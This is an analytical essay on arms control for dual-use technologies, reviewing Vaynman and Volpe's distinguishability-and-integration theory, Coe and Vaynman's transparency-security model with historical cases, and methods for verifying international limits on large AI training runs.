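Commercial hardware explains only part of where entry widens. Drones and the rented computers that hackers use are commercial, but so is much laboratory equipment. The money and time lost to failed attempts separate the cases better. The average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. The hacker with more than 1,200 targets paid roughly $4 per attempt and succeeded with about 8% of them, or $50 per success. An FPV drone costs $600 and reaches its target perhaps 30% of the time, or $2,000 per success. In the laboratory trial, which was only an exercise, 9 of 153 people finished, so each success took 17 people eight weeks.

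Attackers also learn more from failure in some fields than in others. An AI agent trying to break into a server gets a result within seconds, and a drone pilot sees a miss through the goggles. Someone in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed and still not know why. Many attempts can make up for a lack of skill only if each attempt is inexpensive and the results come back quickly. This is also why AI agents have made more difference to hacking than AI guidance has made to drones. The agents make both the attempt and the skill it takes less expensive, whereas a drone still has to be built, paid for and replaced.

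States also benefit when failed attempts cost little, and they can afford many more of them. Armed groups and individuals can now cause costly disruption and kill at close range, but these cases give no evidence that they can defeat a capable army. The gain matters more between states, because a poor country can now buy or build drones that were once out of its reach and use them to threaten a richer neighbour's ships and aircraft.

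This assessment could change fastest for biology. If researchers repeated the eight-week trial with late-2026 models and, say, a third of the assisted novices finished instead of one in twenty, lack of practical skill would no longer be much of a barrier to laboratory work. The remaining barriers would be materials, testing and delivery.

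## Why dual-use technology is hard to limit by treaty

Governments that want to limit a weapon usually want to keep the civilian uses of the same technology. They might want to ban drones that drop grenades but keep drones that survey crops. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something that also has a civilian use. States have still managed to limit warships, long-range missiles and nuclear programmes, though not anti-satellite weapons. Being dual-use therefore doesn't explain why some agreements succeed and others fail. Vaynman and Volpe look for the explanation in two other properties. Dual-use distinguishability is how easily observers can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

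### Detection and disclosure

If military and civilian uses look alike, a state can cheat in plain sight. The other parties then need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch it. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes, shown here with examples from their study:

| Attribute | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical characteristics** | A warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks | The nerve agent sarin and a common industrial chemical are both clear, odourless liquids |
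| **Development** | Shipyards build warships to special designs and mass-produce merchant ships | One enrichment plant can supply both power stations and bombs |
| **Deployment** | Missiles sit in remote silos, space rockets on open launch pads | Early missiles and space rockets used similar pads |
| **Conversion speed** | Turning civilian radar into an air defence system is slow | Many chemical plants could switch to warfare agents quickly |

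Integration affects how much inspectors could learn about things the treaty doesn't cover. Vaynman and Volpe measure integration by a technology's range of uses and its cost per unit, because cheap technologies spread more easily. They score it separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy.

Suppose two rivals banned armed drones and let each other's inspectors into civilian drone factories. The inspectors might discover weaknesses that the army's unarmed drones share. They would learn how many drones the factory could build in a war, and where to bomb or sabotage it. They might also learn the design of a power system that would be valuable to a commercial competitor. If they also visited air bases, they would see other weapons nearby. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns much less about the rest of a country's forces, because nuclear technology has few uses and is mostly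 kept separate from other technology.

Inspections are therefore more necessary when distinguishability is low and more dangerous when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", in which any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much. The table shows how many historical episodes they found for each of the four combinations.

| | Low integration | High integration |
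|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Permissive zone: states need little extra monitoring and risk little by it. Agreements in 2 of 2 episodes | Disclosure problem: states avoid or restrict inspections but can manage without them. Agreements in 16 of 16 |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Detection problem: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Agreements in 3 of 6 | Dead zone: states need inspections and cannot tolerate them. Agreement in 1 of 5 |

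### The historical record

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the Industrial Revolution. Five changed so much that each counts as two episodes, for a total of 29. States reached some kind of agreement in 21 of the 24 episodes outside the dead zone but in only one of the five inside it. By their own scoring, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it.

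The details of the agreements also support this explanation. In eight of the 16 episodes with a disclosure problem, states relied entirely on their own intelligence gathering. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, because spies and attachés could recognise a battleship under construction. When states allowed inspections of tanks or aircraft, they limited inspectors' access. The Korean armistice, for instance, let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports.

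But the people who proposed the theory also scored the episodes, knowing how each had ended. Some scores look generous to the theory. Motor vehicles count as strong support because no treaty limits them, but the summary of results records no attempt to negotiate one. Early rifles, which states had equally little reason to limit, count only as neutral. The total of 21 agreements includes three that victors imposed on defeated countries and several that only restrict exports.

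Battleships and computer viruses also differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of these two properties. The technologies that moved from one zone to another are more informative, because much else about them stayed the same.

### Rockets, satellites and drones

Rockets were hard to limit at first, though they became easier to limit later. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified intercontinental missile, and in 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes still shared boosters and launch sites. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both sides' missiles and bombers. Under the proposal, each side would have declared its factories for space rockets, announced every launch and let observers inspect the rocket beforehand. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. American officials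 privately had doubts too, because inspectors might learn how American warheads were designed to get past defences.

Over the next few years, the two kinds of rocket became less alike. Space rockets became larger to lift heavier loads, and crews spent days preparing them on open pads. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so the superpowers put them in hardened silos and, later, on mobile launchers. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles.

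Vaynman and Volpe argue against the obvious alternative explanation, better spy satellites, because satellites had already helped the Americans find the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962. The difficulty was working out what the facilities were for. This is a good argument, but it doesn't address the balance of power. In 1964 the Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up, which gave it a separate reason to refuse a freeze. By the 1970s it had caught up. The change in rocket design made an agreement easier to verify, but we can't tell from this case how much that contributed.

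Satellites became harder to limit by treaty as the technology developed. An early satellite could do only a few things, and its orbit often revealed its purpose. The United States was therefore willing to sign the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, without any provision for inspections. It also thought the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat, since missiles could deliver warheads more cheaply. In the 1970s both countries developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with others. A craft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Meanwhile, armies began to depend on satellites for targeting and navigation, and companies used them for shipping and surveying.

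The superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because spacecraft built for other missions could attack satellites. It also said that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

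Bad relations between the superpowers don't fully explain these failures. The same two governments signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979, while the first anti-satellite talks were stalling. In 1987 they agreed to intrusive inspections of intermediate-range missiles but made no such progress on satellites. This is the most convincing comparison in the study, because the countries and the years are the same and only the technology differs. But the Reagan administration was pursuing missile defences in space at the time, and a government that doesn't want a treaty has an incentive to say it can't be verified.

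Drones are the clearest case of commercial progress undermining existing controls. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, supplier countries agreed in 1987 to restrict exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Hardly anyone except the armed forces used drones until 2006, when the American aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. Competition for civilian customers then made small drones much cheaper and more capable, years before they became important in Ukraine. Vaynman and Volpe report in their online appendix that by 2012 the regime covered only 7% of drone systems. States have not agreed on any new limits since.

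However, the regime restricted only sales to other countries. Its members did not limit their own drones, so its decline is weak evidence of whether rivals could have agreed to do so. Later proposals also made too little progress to show whether verification would have been the obstacle.

Civilian progress seems to make arms control harder when civilian and military users want the same things. Their needs differed with rockets, since space agencies wanted to lift heavy loads and generals wanted to launch quickly, so engineers built different rockets for them. Rifles also diverged after 1840, when armies adopted faster-firing weapons whose extra speed was of little use to hunters. With satellites and drones, civilian and military users wanted many of the same things, such as good sensors, manoeuvrability and a low price. Companies and armies also want mostly the same things from AI, including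 models that reason well, write good code and follow instructions.

### Why nuclear plants have inspectors and biological laboratories do not

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart by all four attributes. Most nuclear power stations need uranium in which 3 to 5% of the atoms are the easily split kind, and the plant that produces it can keep enriching it until it is suitable for a bomb. The US State Department concluded in 1968 that the countries with the most developed civilian programmes would be closest to having nuclear weapons. Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty of the same year requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

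Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to low integration. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they didn't mention any risk to the rest of their country's defences. They also recognised that inspections could reassure the Soviets that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, giving Moscow less reason to attack. The 2015 agreement with Iran followed the same pattern. Iran accepted some of the most intrusive inspections ever devised but refused to discuss limits on anything outside its nuclear programme.

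The superpowers' influence also mattered. They were determined to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the treaty did not require them to open their own weapons programmes to inspectors. President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the agency inspect American civilian plants, partly to calm fears of industrial espionage, but the United States gave up little by doing so. The case shows that states will accept inspections of an isolated technology when stronger states press them to. It is weaker evidence of what the United States and China would accept from each other.

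The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no verification system, is the only agreement in the dead zone. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe compare it with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which provides for intrusive inspections. They give chemical and biological weapons the same scores because both are hard to distinguish from civilian products, have few military uses and are related to industries that reach across the economy. They argue that the treaties differ because by the 1990s the chemical industry was mature, heavily regulated and had few secrets worth stealing, so governments could persuade it to accept inspectors, whereas biotechnology companies were still making breakthroughs they wanted to protect and strongly opposed inspections.

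This explains the later history of the biological convention better than its origin. There was hardly a biotechnology industry to protect when countries signed the convention in 1972. Scientists developed the main technique for genetic engineering a year later, and American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982. The negotiators left out verification largely because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, which it considered of little military use, and it assumed that others had little reason to cheat. That assumption was wrong, and the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret programme. Commercial secrecy became a serious obstacle later, when negotiators tried to add a verification system, an attempt that failed in the early 2000s.

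The comparison also exposes a weakness in the theory. Chemical and biological weapons have identical scores, so Vaynman and Volpe assigned them to different zones by examining whether military or commercial concerns had prevailed in the negotiations. That left enough freedom for the theory to fit either outcome. It would be more useful if it also measured how many valuable secrets an industry has. By that measure, AI looks more like biotechnology than chemicals, because leading AI companies spend billions of dollars on methods that their competitors would like to copy.

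### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military and civilian systems to look the same from the outside, with any difference hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell them apart. But AI will be part of so many weapons and products that states will fear what even a limited inspection could reveal. They argue that this problem would remain even after everyone understood what AI could do in war.

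Vaynman and Volpe's forecast goes beyond their evidence. Their 24 technologies are all weapons or platforms for weapons. They deliberately left out components, means of production, and technologies that only improve or support other weapons. Their appendix scores some of the excluded technologies, and semiconductors, electricity, satellite navigation and the internal combustion engine would all fall in the dead zone. No treaty limits any of these. Counting them would have made the theory look more successful, but it would have been misleading, because states had little to gain from limiting them. Vaynman and Volpe also describe AI as an enabling technology, so the lack of treaties on the technologies most like it is not evidence that a treaty on AI would fail.

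Their reasoning could still apply to AI, though more to some forms than others. A general-purpose model is almost impossible to classify as civilian or military, while a finished weapon is easier to recognise. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need to establish whether a person approves each attack, and a software update can change that overnight without altering a drone's appearance.

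"Insurmountable" is too strong, because the conclusion rests on only five episodes and one of them produced a treaty. A technology can also change zones, as rockets did. AI might do so if armies came to rely on specialised systems that looked different from commercial ones, but armies are currently buying versions of commercial models.

3D printing, another enabling technology that the study excluded, shows why such forecasts are difficult. By the late 2010s, nuclear companies in several countries were experimenting with printed reactor parts. A traditional factory needs moulds and special tools that offer clues about what it makes, but a printer can make many different parts from digital files that can be emailed. This could make a secret weapons programme harder to detect. Yet printing systems can also keep detailed records of what they produce, and a government could share those records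 to show more convincingly than before that its programme was peaceful. Or printing may change very little, because countries have long been able to make parts for simple enrichment centrifuges in basic workshops.

Even good records can fail to settle whether someone has broken a treaty. Suppose an inspector at a civilian nuclear company found a file for printing a plutonium sphere, and the company called it an experiment unrelated to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members without nuclear weapons from manufacturing them but doesn't list the activities that count as manufacturing, so the inspector would have grounds for suspicion but no clear violation. AI developers can also keep detailed records of how they train their models and how people use them. A state might use such records to show what its systems are for, if it could share them without revealing its secrets.

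### Whether a superintelligence project would be easier to limit

Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on AI in general is unlikely to work, but they argue that a project to build superintelligence would belong in the opposite corner of the table. It would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI work because it would need the very largest data centres, which are visible by satellite. It would not be integrated into the economy or the armed forces, because nobody can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. States could limit what inspectors learned by keeping the chips that train such a system away from those that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman add that states would tolerate some leaks for the sake of a treaty that prevented such a dangerous race.

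They acknowledge that the project would be harder to distinguish if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites, or if better methods greatly reduced the computing power that training needs.

Inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is for from its size, because companies already build enormous ones to train and run commercial models. An attempt to build superintelligence might look just like work on the next commercial model, and the developers might not know beforehand which they were doing. The company would also use the same staff, code and chips as for its existing products, some of which armies and intelligence agencies already use. Inspectors would therefore have access to some of the most valuable commercial secrets in the world.

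The claim is more plausible if a government runs the project at its own sites, separate from commercial work, as with the original Manhattan Project. Such a project would resemble a nuclear programme, and states might accept intrusive inspections of it. The way companies develop AI today puts a superintelligence project much closer to the dead zone.

States could avoid having to distinguish between projects by limiting all very large training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors would then need to measure only how much computing power a project used. The naval treaty of 1922 worked somewhat like this, since it capped the size and number of battleships and nobody had to judge how they would be used. But battleships had no civilian customers, whereas a limit on all large training runs would also stop companies from developing better commercial models. The more an economy depends on those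 models, the more the limit would hurt it. Integration can therefore obstruct a treaty even when verification is easy, an effect that Vaynman and Volpe mention but do not measure separately.

### Limiting behaviour instead of possession

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states focus more on how others use a dual-use technology than on who has it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol took this approach to chemical and biological weapons. It banned their use in war but let states make and store them, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. States didn't need to inspect factories, because a gas attack is much easier to observe than a secret stockpile.

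The disadvantage is that a violation is discovered only after it has done harm. Italy had ratified the protocol but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and the ban did nothing to protect the victims. The major European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, despite having large stocks. Fear of retaliation probably explains this better than the protocol does, but retaliation was possible only because the protocol let them keep those stocks.

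For a rule about behaviour to work, others must also be able to see the act and identify who was responsible. If a state broke a ban on cyberattacks against power grids, the blackout would be obvious, but the victim might not be able to prove who caused it. A rule that people must make certain decisions is even harder to verify. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, but even after a launch, outsiders might not be able to tell whether a person or a program had made the decision.

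Some rules can give earlier warning. States could agree, for example, that no spacecraft may come within a certain distance of another country's satellite without permission. The rule would apply whether the craft was designed to clear debris or destroy satellites, and a violation would be visible before any damage occurred. A similar rule could keep armed drones a fixed distance from a disputed border, whatever software they carried.

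This approach best suits weapons whose first use a state could survive and respond to. An illegal drone strike may kill people, but the state attacked can still retaliate, impose sanctions or leave the treaty. The approach would be much less suitable for a superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive military advantage, as Katzke and Futerman assume it would. The first violation might leave nobody able to respond, so states that believed in this danger would have to limit development itself, despite the difficulties of verification.

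## Whether compliance can be verified without exposing secrets

To check a limit on development, inspectors have to visit the places where it happens, which are usually full of secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states have limited so few weapons by agreement. Arming is wasteful in the way Fearon said war is, because rivals could agree to the settlement that arming would produce and save the money. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why rivals don't do this, is not enough, because a state that keeps its word could prove it by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. States refuse because the inspectors would also see things that help an enemy.

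Coe and Vaynman describe a transparency-security trade-off in arms control. The monitoring state must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Vaynman's later work with Volpe examines two conditions that make the trade-off worse: low distinguishability, when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and high integration, when the technology is widely embedded in both military and civilian activities.

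### When a deal holds without inspections

In Coe and Vaynman's model, B might try to arm and A tries to detect the attempt. In each period, A offers B a share of what they are disputing. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to try to arm. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is obvious to everyone, and A has to offer B more from then on. If the attempt fails, A still learns about it with probability *τ*, the detection rate. Under a deal, B promises not to arm and A makes more generous offers, which stop if A catches B cheating.

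A deal without inspections is possible only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλ*(*W* − *V*)

The discount factor *δ* is how much a state values the next period relative to this one. *W* is what the future is worth to B once B has armed, and *V* is what it is worth to B without a deal. *S* is the value that the deal keeps the two states from wasting on arming or fighting.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which equals the chance of success times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is B's expected loss from cheating. A can reward B with at most *S*, since any larger reward would leave A better off without the deal. B loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, because the new weapons are obvious, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The deal holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the temptation.

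The numbers in this example are invented for this reference, but the formulas come from the paper and from the online appendix by Coe and Vaynman. Suppose the total value to divide is 10, with *δ* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.1, *W* = 9 and *V* = 4. If the two states fight, A gets 5 and B gets 4, so conflict destroys 1.

| Cost of each arming attempt | What happens without a deal | What a deal saves | B's temptation | Detection rate needed |
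|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.30** | A starts a conflict | 1.00 | 0.15 | About 7% |
| **0.15** | A tolerates B's arming | 0.79 | 0.30 | About 36% |
| **0.05** | A tolerates B's arming | 0.26 | 0.40 | No rate is high enough |

In the top row, B would spend a discounted average of 1.58 on repeated attempts before it succeeded. That would leave 8.42 for the two states to share in peace, less than the 9 that would remain after a conflict, so A prefers to fight. A deal saves the 1 that fighting would destroy. When an attempt costs 0.15, B's average spending falls to 0.79 and leaves 9.21, so A tolerates B's arming. A deal then saves only the 0.79 that B would have spent.

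In this model, cheaper weapons make an agreement harder to reach because B is more tempted to cheat and A has smaller savings with which to reward B. This is a serious problem for AI, because commercial customers pay for much of the hardware and research that a state would otherwise have to buy in order to cheat.

The bottom row falls outside the assumptions of Coe and Vaynman's model, in which each period is so short that B has little chance of succeeding before A can react. Under that assumption, some detection rate below 100% is always enough. In the example, B has a 10% chance of succeeding before A learns anything. If A checked ten times as often, with B's costs and chances of success per check reduced to match, a detection rate of about 18% per check, or about 86% over the original period, would be enough. Monitoring therefore has to be fast as well as accurate.

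Inspections can raise the detection rate, but they can also prevent a deal by revealing B's defences to A. In the middle row, B could send the inspectors home and arm openly, which would be worth about 4.33 to it. B won't accept less than that, so A can get at most about 5.67 of the 10. Before the inspections, A could expect 5 from a conflict. If what the inspectors learn raises that above 5.67, no division will satisfy both sides.

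The model also predicts that a state already good at nuclear technology needs closer monitoring, because it could build a bomb quickly. It predicts that banning the state's nuclear weapons completely requires more monitoring than limiting it to a hundred, because one secret bomb matters much more to a rival if the state otherwise has none than if it already has a hundred.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

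After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain the obstruction by where the inspectors needed to go. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him personally. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

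Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq could have proved its innocence and avoided the war of 2003. The recordings are good evidence of Iraq's motives, but the conclusion is less certain. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into palaces, but the United States still invaded four months later. Some American leaders wanted a new government in Iraq whatever the inspectors found.

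British records from between the world wars are clearer evidence. The naval treaties needed no inspectors, but limits on armies and air forces did, because conscripts could quickly become soldiers and aircraft factories could switch to bombers. The Allies knew that such inspections could work, since they had supervised Germany's disarmament. But the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how small Britain's stocks of war material had become, which its First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that the French would see how little the promise was worth. Inspections can therefore expose weaknesses that a state is hiding from its friends.

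Coe and Vaynman also found little evidence that governments had chosen to limit warships because they considered them offensive weapons. Each delegation tended to argue that the weapons it relied on most were defensive.

The superpowers understood the trade-off from the start of the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union evidently did not object to inspections in principle, since in 1959 it accepted them in Antarctica, where it had no important military secrets. It was rejecting them at home in the same period.

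The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how a change in method can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. Satellites could lose track of the missiles' mobile launchers, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections either. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. The Americans devised a sensor that could show which type was leaving the factory without revealing the design of the permitted missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device used under the treaty, which told the two missiles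 apart by the neutrons they gave off.

Other Cold War evidence is harder to interpret. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the SALT talks to better satellites, but Vaynman later rejected this explanation in her work with Volpe. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. Governments may therefore have argued about inspections to hide that they did not want an agreement. The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes them important cases but doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

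### AI as a monitoring tool

A technology that helps states monitor an agreement can also help them spy. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman proposes three tests of whether a new monitoring technology makes agreements more likely:

- **Unilateral observation:** whether it lets a state see more from outside, without the rival's permission.
- **Demonstrable control:** whether the monitoring state can prove that it collects only what the agreement allows.
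- **Concealment:** whether it makes violations, or unrelated secrets, easier to hide.

Small commercial satellites do well on these tests. They let states see more from orbit, and using them for verification reveals nothing extra because they would be overhead with or without an agreement. A human inspector does badly on demonstrable control because the host can decide which rooms the inspector enters but can't stop the inspector from looking around or find out what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera does better because both sides can agree on where it points and how sharp its pictures are.

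AI clearly improves what a state can observe on its own, because it can search images and signals for mobile missiles or changes at a base. It could also detect the tremors of a small nuclear test in large amounts of earthquake data. Vaynman warned that such systems fail in strange ways on unfamiliar data. Treaty violations are likely to be unfamiliar because they are rare.

She rates AI very poorly on demonstrable control. An inspected state used to have a reasonable idea of what it needed to hide. If its rival can use AI to combine thousands of minor details, the state no longer knows which of them are dangerous to reveal. The rival could offer reassurance by explaining how its system works, but that would expose the rival's own secrets, and even the system's designers may not be able to explain its results.

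AI also helps cheaters with concealment, since they could use the kinds of deception Geist and Blumenthal described. Analysts would probably expose a fake satellite picture by comparing it with others, but a few days of confusion might be enough to hide a missile test. AI could help an honest state too, by hiding secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement, which would make that state more willing to accept inspections. Vaynman judges that AI makes agreements less likely overall.

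Vaynman's examples date from 2021, and AI systems now interpret images and documents much better. This makes AI more useful for monitoring, but it also makes it harder for a state to control what others learn about it, since a more capable system can infer more from the same data. Two states could reduce this problem by choosing an open-weight model, testing their own copies and running it on a sealed computer that reports only an agreed result. Vaynman notes that states can more easily accept a monitoring technology they both understand, even an outdated one. But nobody could stop either state from using a better, secret system to analyse whatever the sealed computer reported.

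### Checking limits on large training runs

Many proposals for international agreements on AI would limit how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a set number of total operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at about 40% of their rated speed, would perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month. A developer would therefore need only 1,000 of these chips for about a month to reach the strictest limit, but 100,000 for about ten months to reach the loosest.

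According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would mainly have to check that developers use declared chips as they say they do and that nobody has a large hidden supply. The following four methods each cover part of this.

**Chip inventories.** A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, the memory they need and the machines that print them. Governments could therefore register every new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but had matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. They think other sources could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If all of those were in one place and as fast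 as an H100, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in a month. Nobody is likely to have gathered them all, but public records can't rule out a much smaller hidden cluster.

A register also needs some way to check that chips stay where their owners say. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a method that uses trusted computers at known locations to send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The network of trusted computers might cost less than $1 million over several years. Even a perfect register would show only where the chips are, not whether they are running a forbidden program.

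Large data centres are easier to detect from outside than small ones. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. One open study used satellite images to identify every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, but missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. Power records are also less useful for detecting small sites. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

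The choice of limit therefore matters. Without deliberate concealment, satellites would probably find a site able to train a model with 10²⁵ operations in a month, but they could easily miss one able to do 10²⁴. Intelligence agencies may do better than a single public study, but a determined cheater could also do more to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an extreme case, a secret undersea site with 100,000 chips. It concludes that such a site is technically possible but would be harder to build in secret than alternatives such as one in a mine, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked.

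A data centre's power use indicates its purpose no better than its size does. Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing. No published study had measured how often a power-based test would raise a false alarm.

Cloud companies already record which customers use which chips, for how long and with how much electricity, for billing. Software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when training is spread across several companies. The records also don't cover chips that a government or developer runs privately. The H100 chip has built-in counters that track its operations, but engineers designed these to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software might be able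 to falsify them.

A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with a list of the data it used. Inspectors could then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that the results match. The developer would also hand over a cryptographic hash of each file when it was saved. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it would reveal any later change to the file without revealing what the file contains. These methods can show that a declared training run happened as described, but not that the developer trained nothing else on other chips.

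| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip inventories** | Who owns chips and, with location checks, where they are | Chips sold before the register began, smuggled chips, and what chips are used for | Trade data usable now; a global register needs engineering work |
| **Observation of data centres** | Large sites under construction or in use | Small or well-hidden sites, and the purpose of large ones | Usable now above about 10 megawatts |
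| **Usage records** | How much computing each customer used | Private sites, disguised work and false reports | Usable now with honest companies; unproven against cheats |
| **Cryptographic proofs** | That a declared training run took place as described | Training that nobody declared | Needs research |

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. Building secure meters into AI chips could take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work had started when Ansari published these estimates in April 2026, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then, more companies and countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make a register harder to keep.

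Devices fitted to existing data centres could be ready sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led by the Oxford researcher Ben Harack and among the most optimistic, argues that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It expects much greater difficulty with AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Baker and colleagues also think the technical problems are solvable, but warned in 2025 that cheaters could probably get around the devices until much more research and testing had been done. The two views are compatible because the optimistic one assumes a large effort that governments would first have to pay for.

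Inspectors could rely partly on people. Large AI projects employ many staff, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage among six layers of verification, and these three require little new technology. But it is hard to assess how well they would work. A company engineer in a democracy might report a secret project to an international body, while an engineer in a military laboratory under an authoritarian government would risk far more by doing so.

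Even perfect measurement of computing power might not keep a limit effective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the same two problems that Katzke and Futerman acknowledged: better training methods and runs split among small sites. Lowering the limit would deal with better training methods, but it would bring thousands of harder-to-find sites under the agreement. A treaty could also restrict research into better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check for such research, some aimed at secret projects. Research needs fewer visible machines than a large training run, so satellites would help less.

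### Whether inspectors can learn only one thing

Scientists working on nuclear disarmament have looked for ways to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is made. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes one approach, in which inspectors compare the object with a warhead they know is genuine. A mask between the objects and the detector scrambles both readings in the same way. The inspectors don't know what the mask is made of, so they can tell whether the readings match but can't work out the design.

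Similar ideas exist for AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. The devices would record hashes of the data, and the owner would keep the data itself. An auditor could later pick a hash and ask for the matching data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. If the owner had changed anything, the hash would no longer match. The paper does not try to solve the problem of undeclared computers.

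The checks must still run on a computer that neither side can corrupt. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests that each state repeat a sample of the work on hardware it trusts, and that the two compare results. This would remove the need for chips that both sides trust. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that tools of this kind could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

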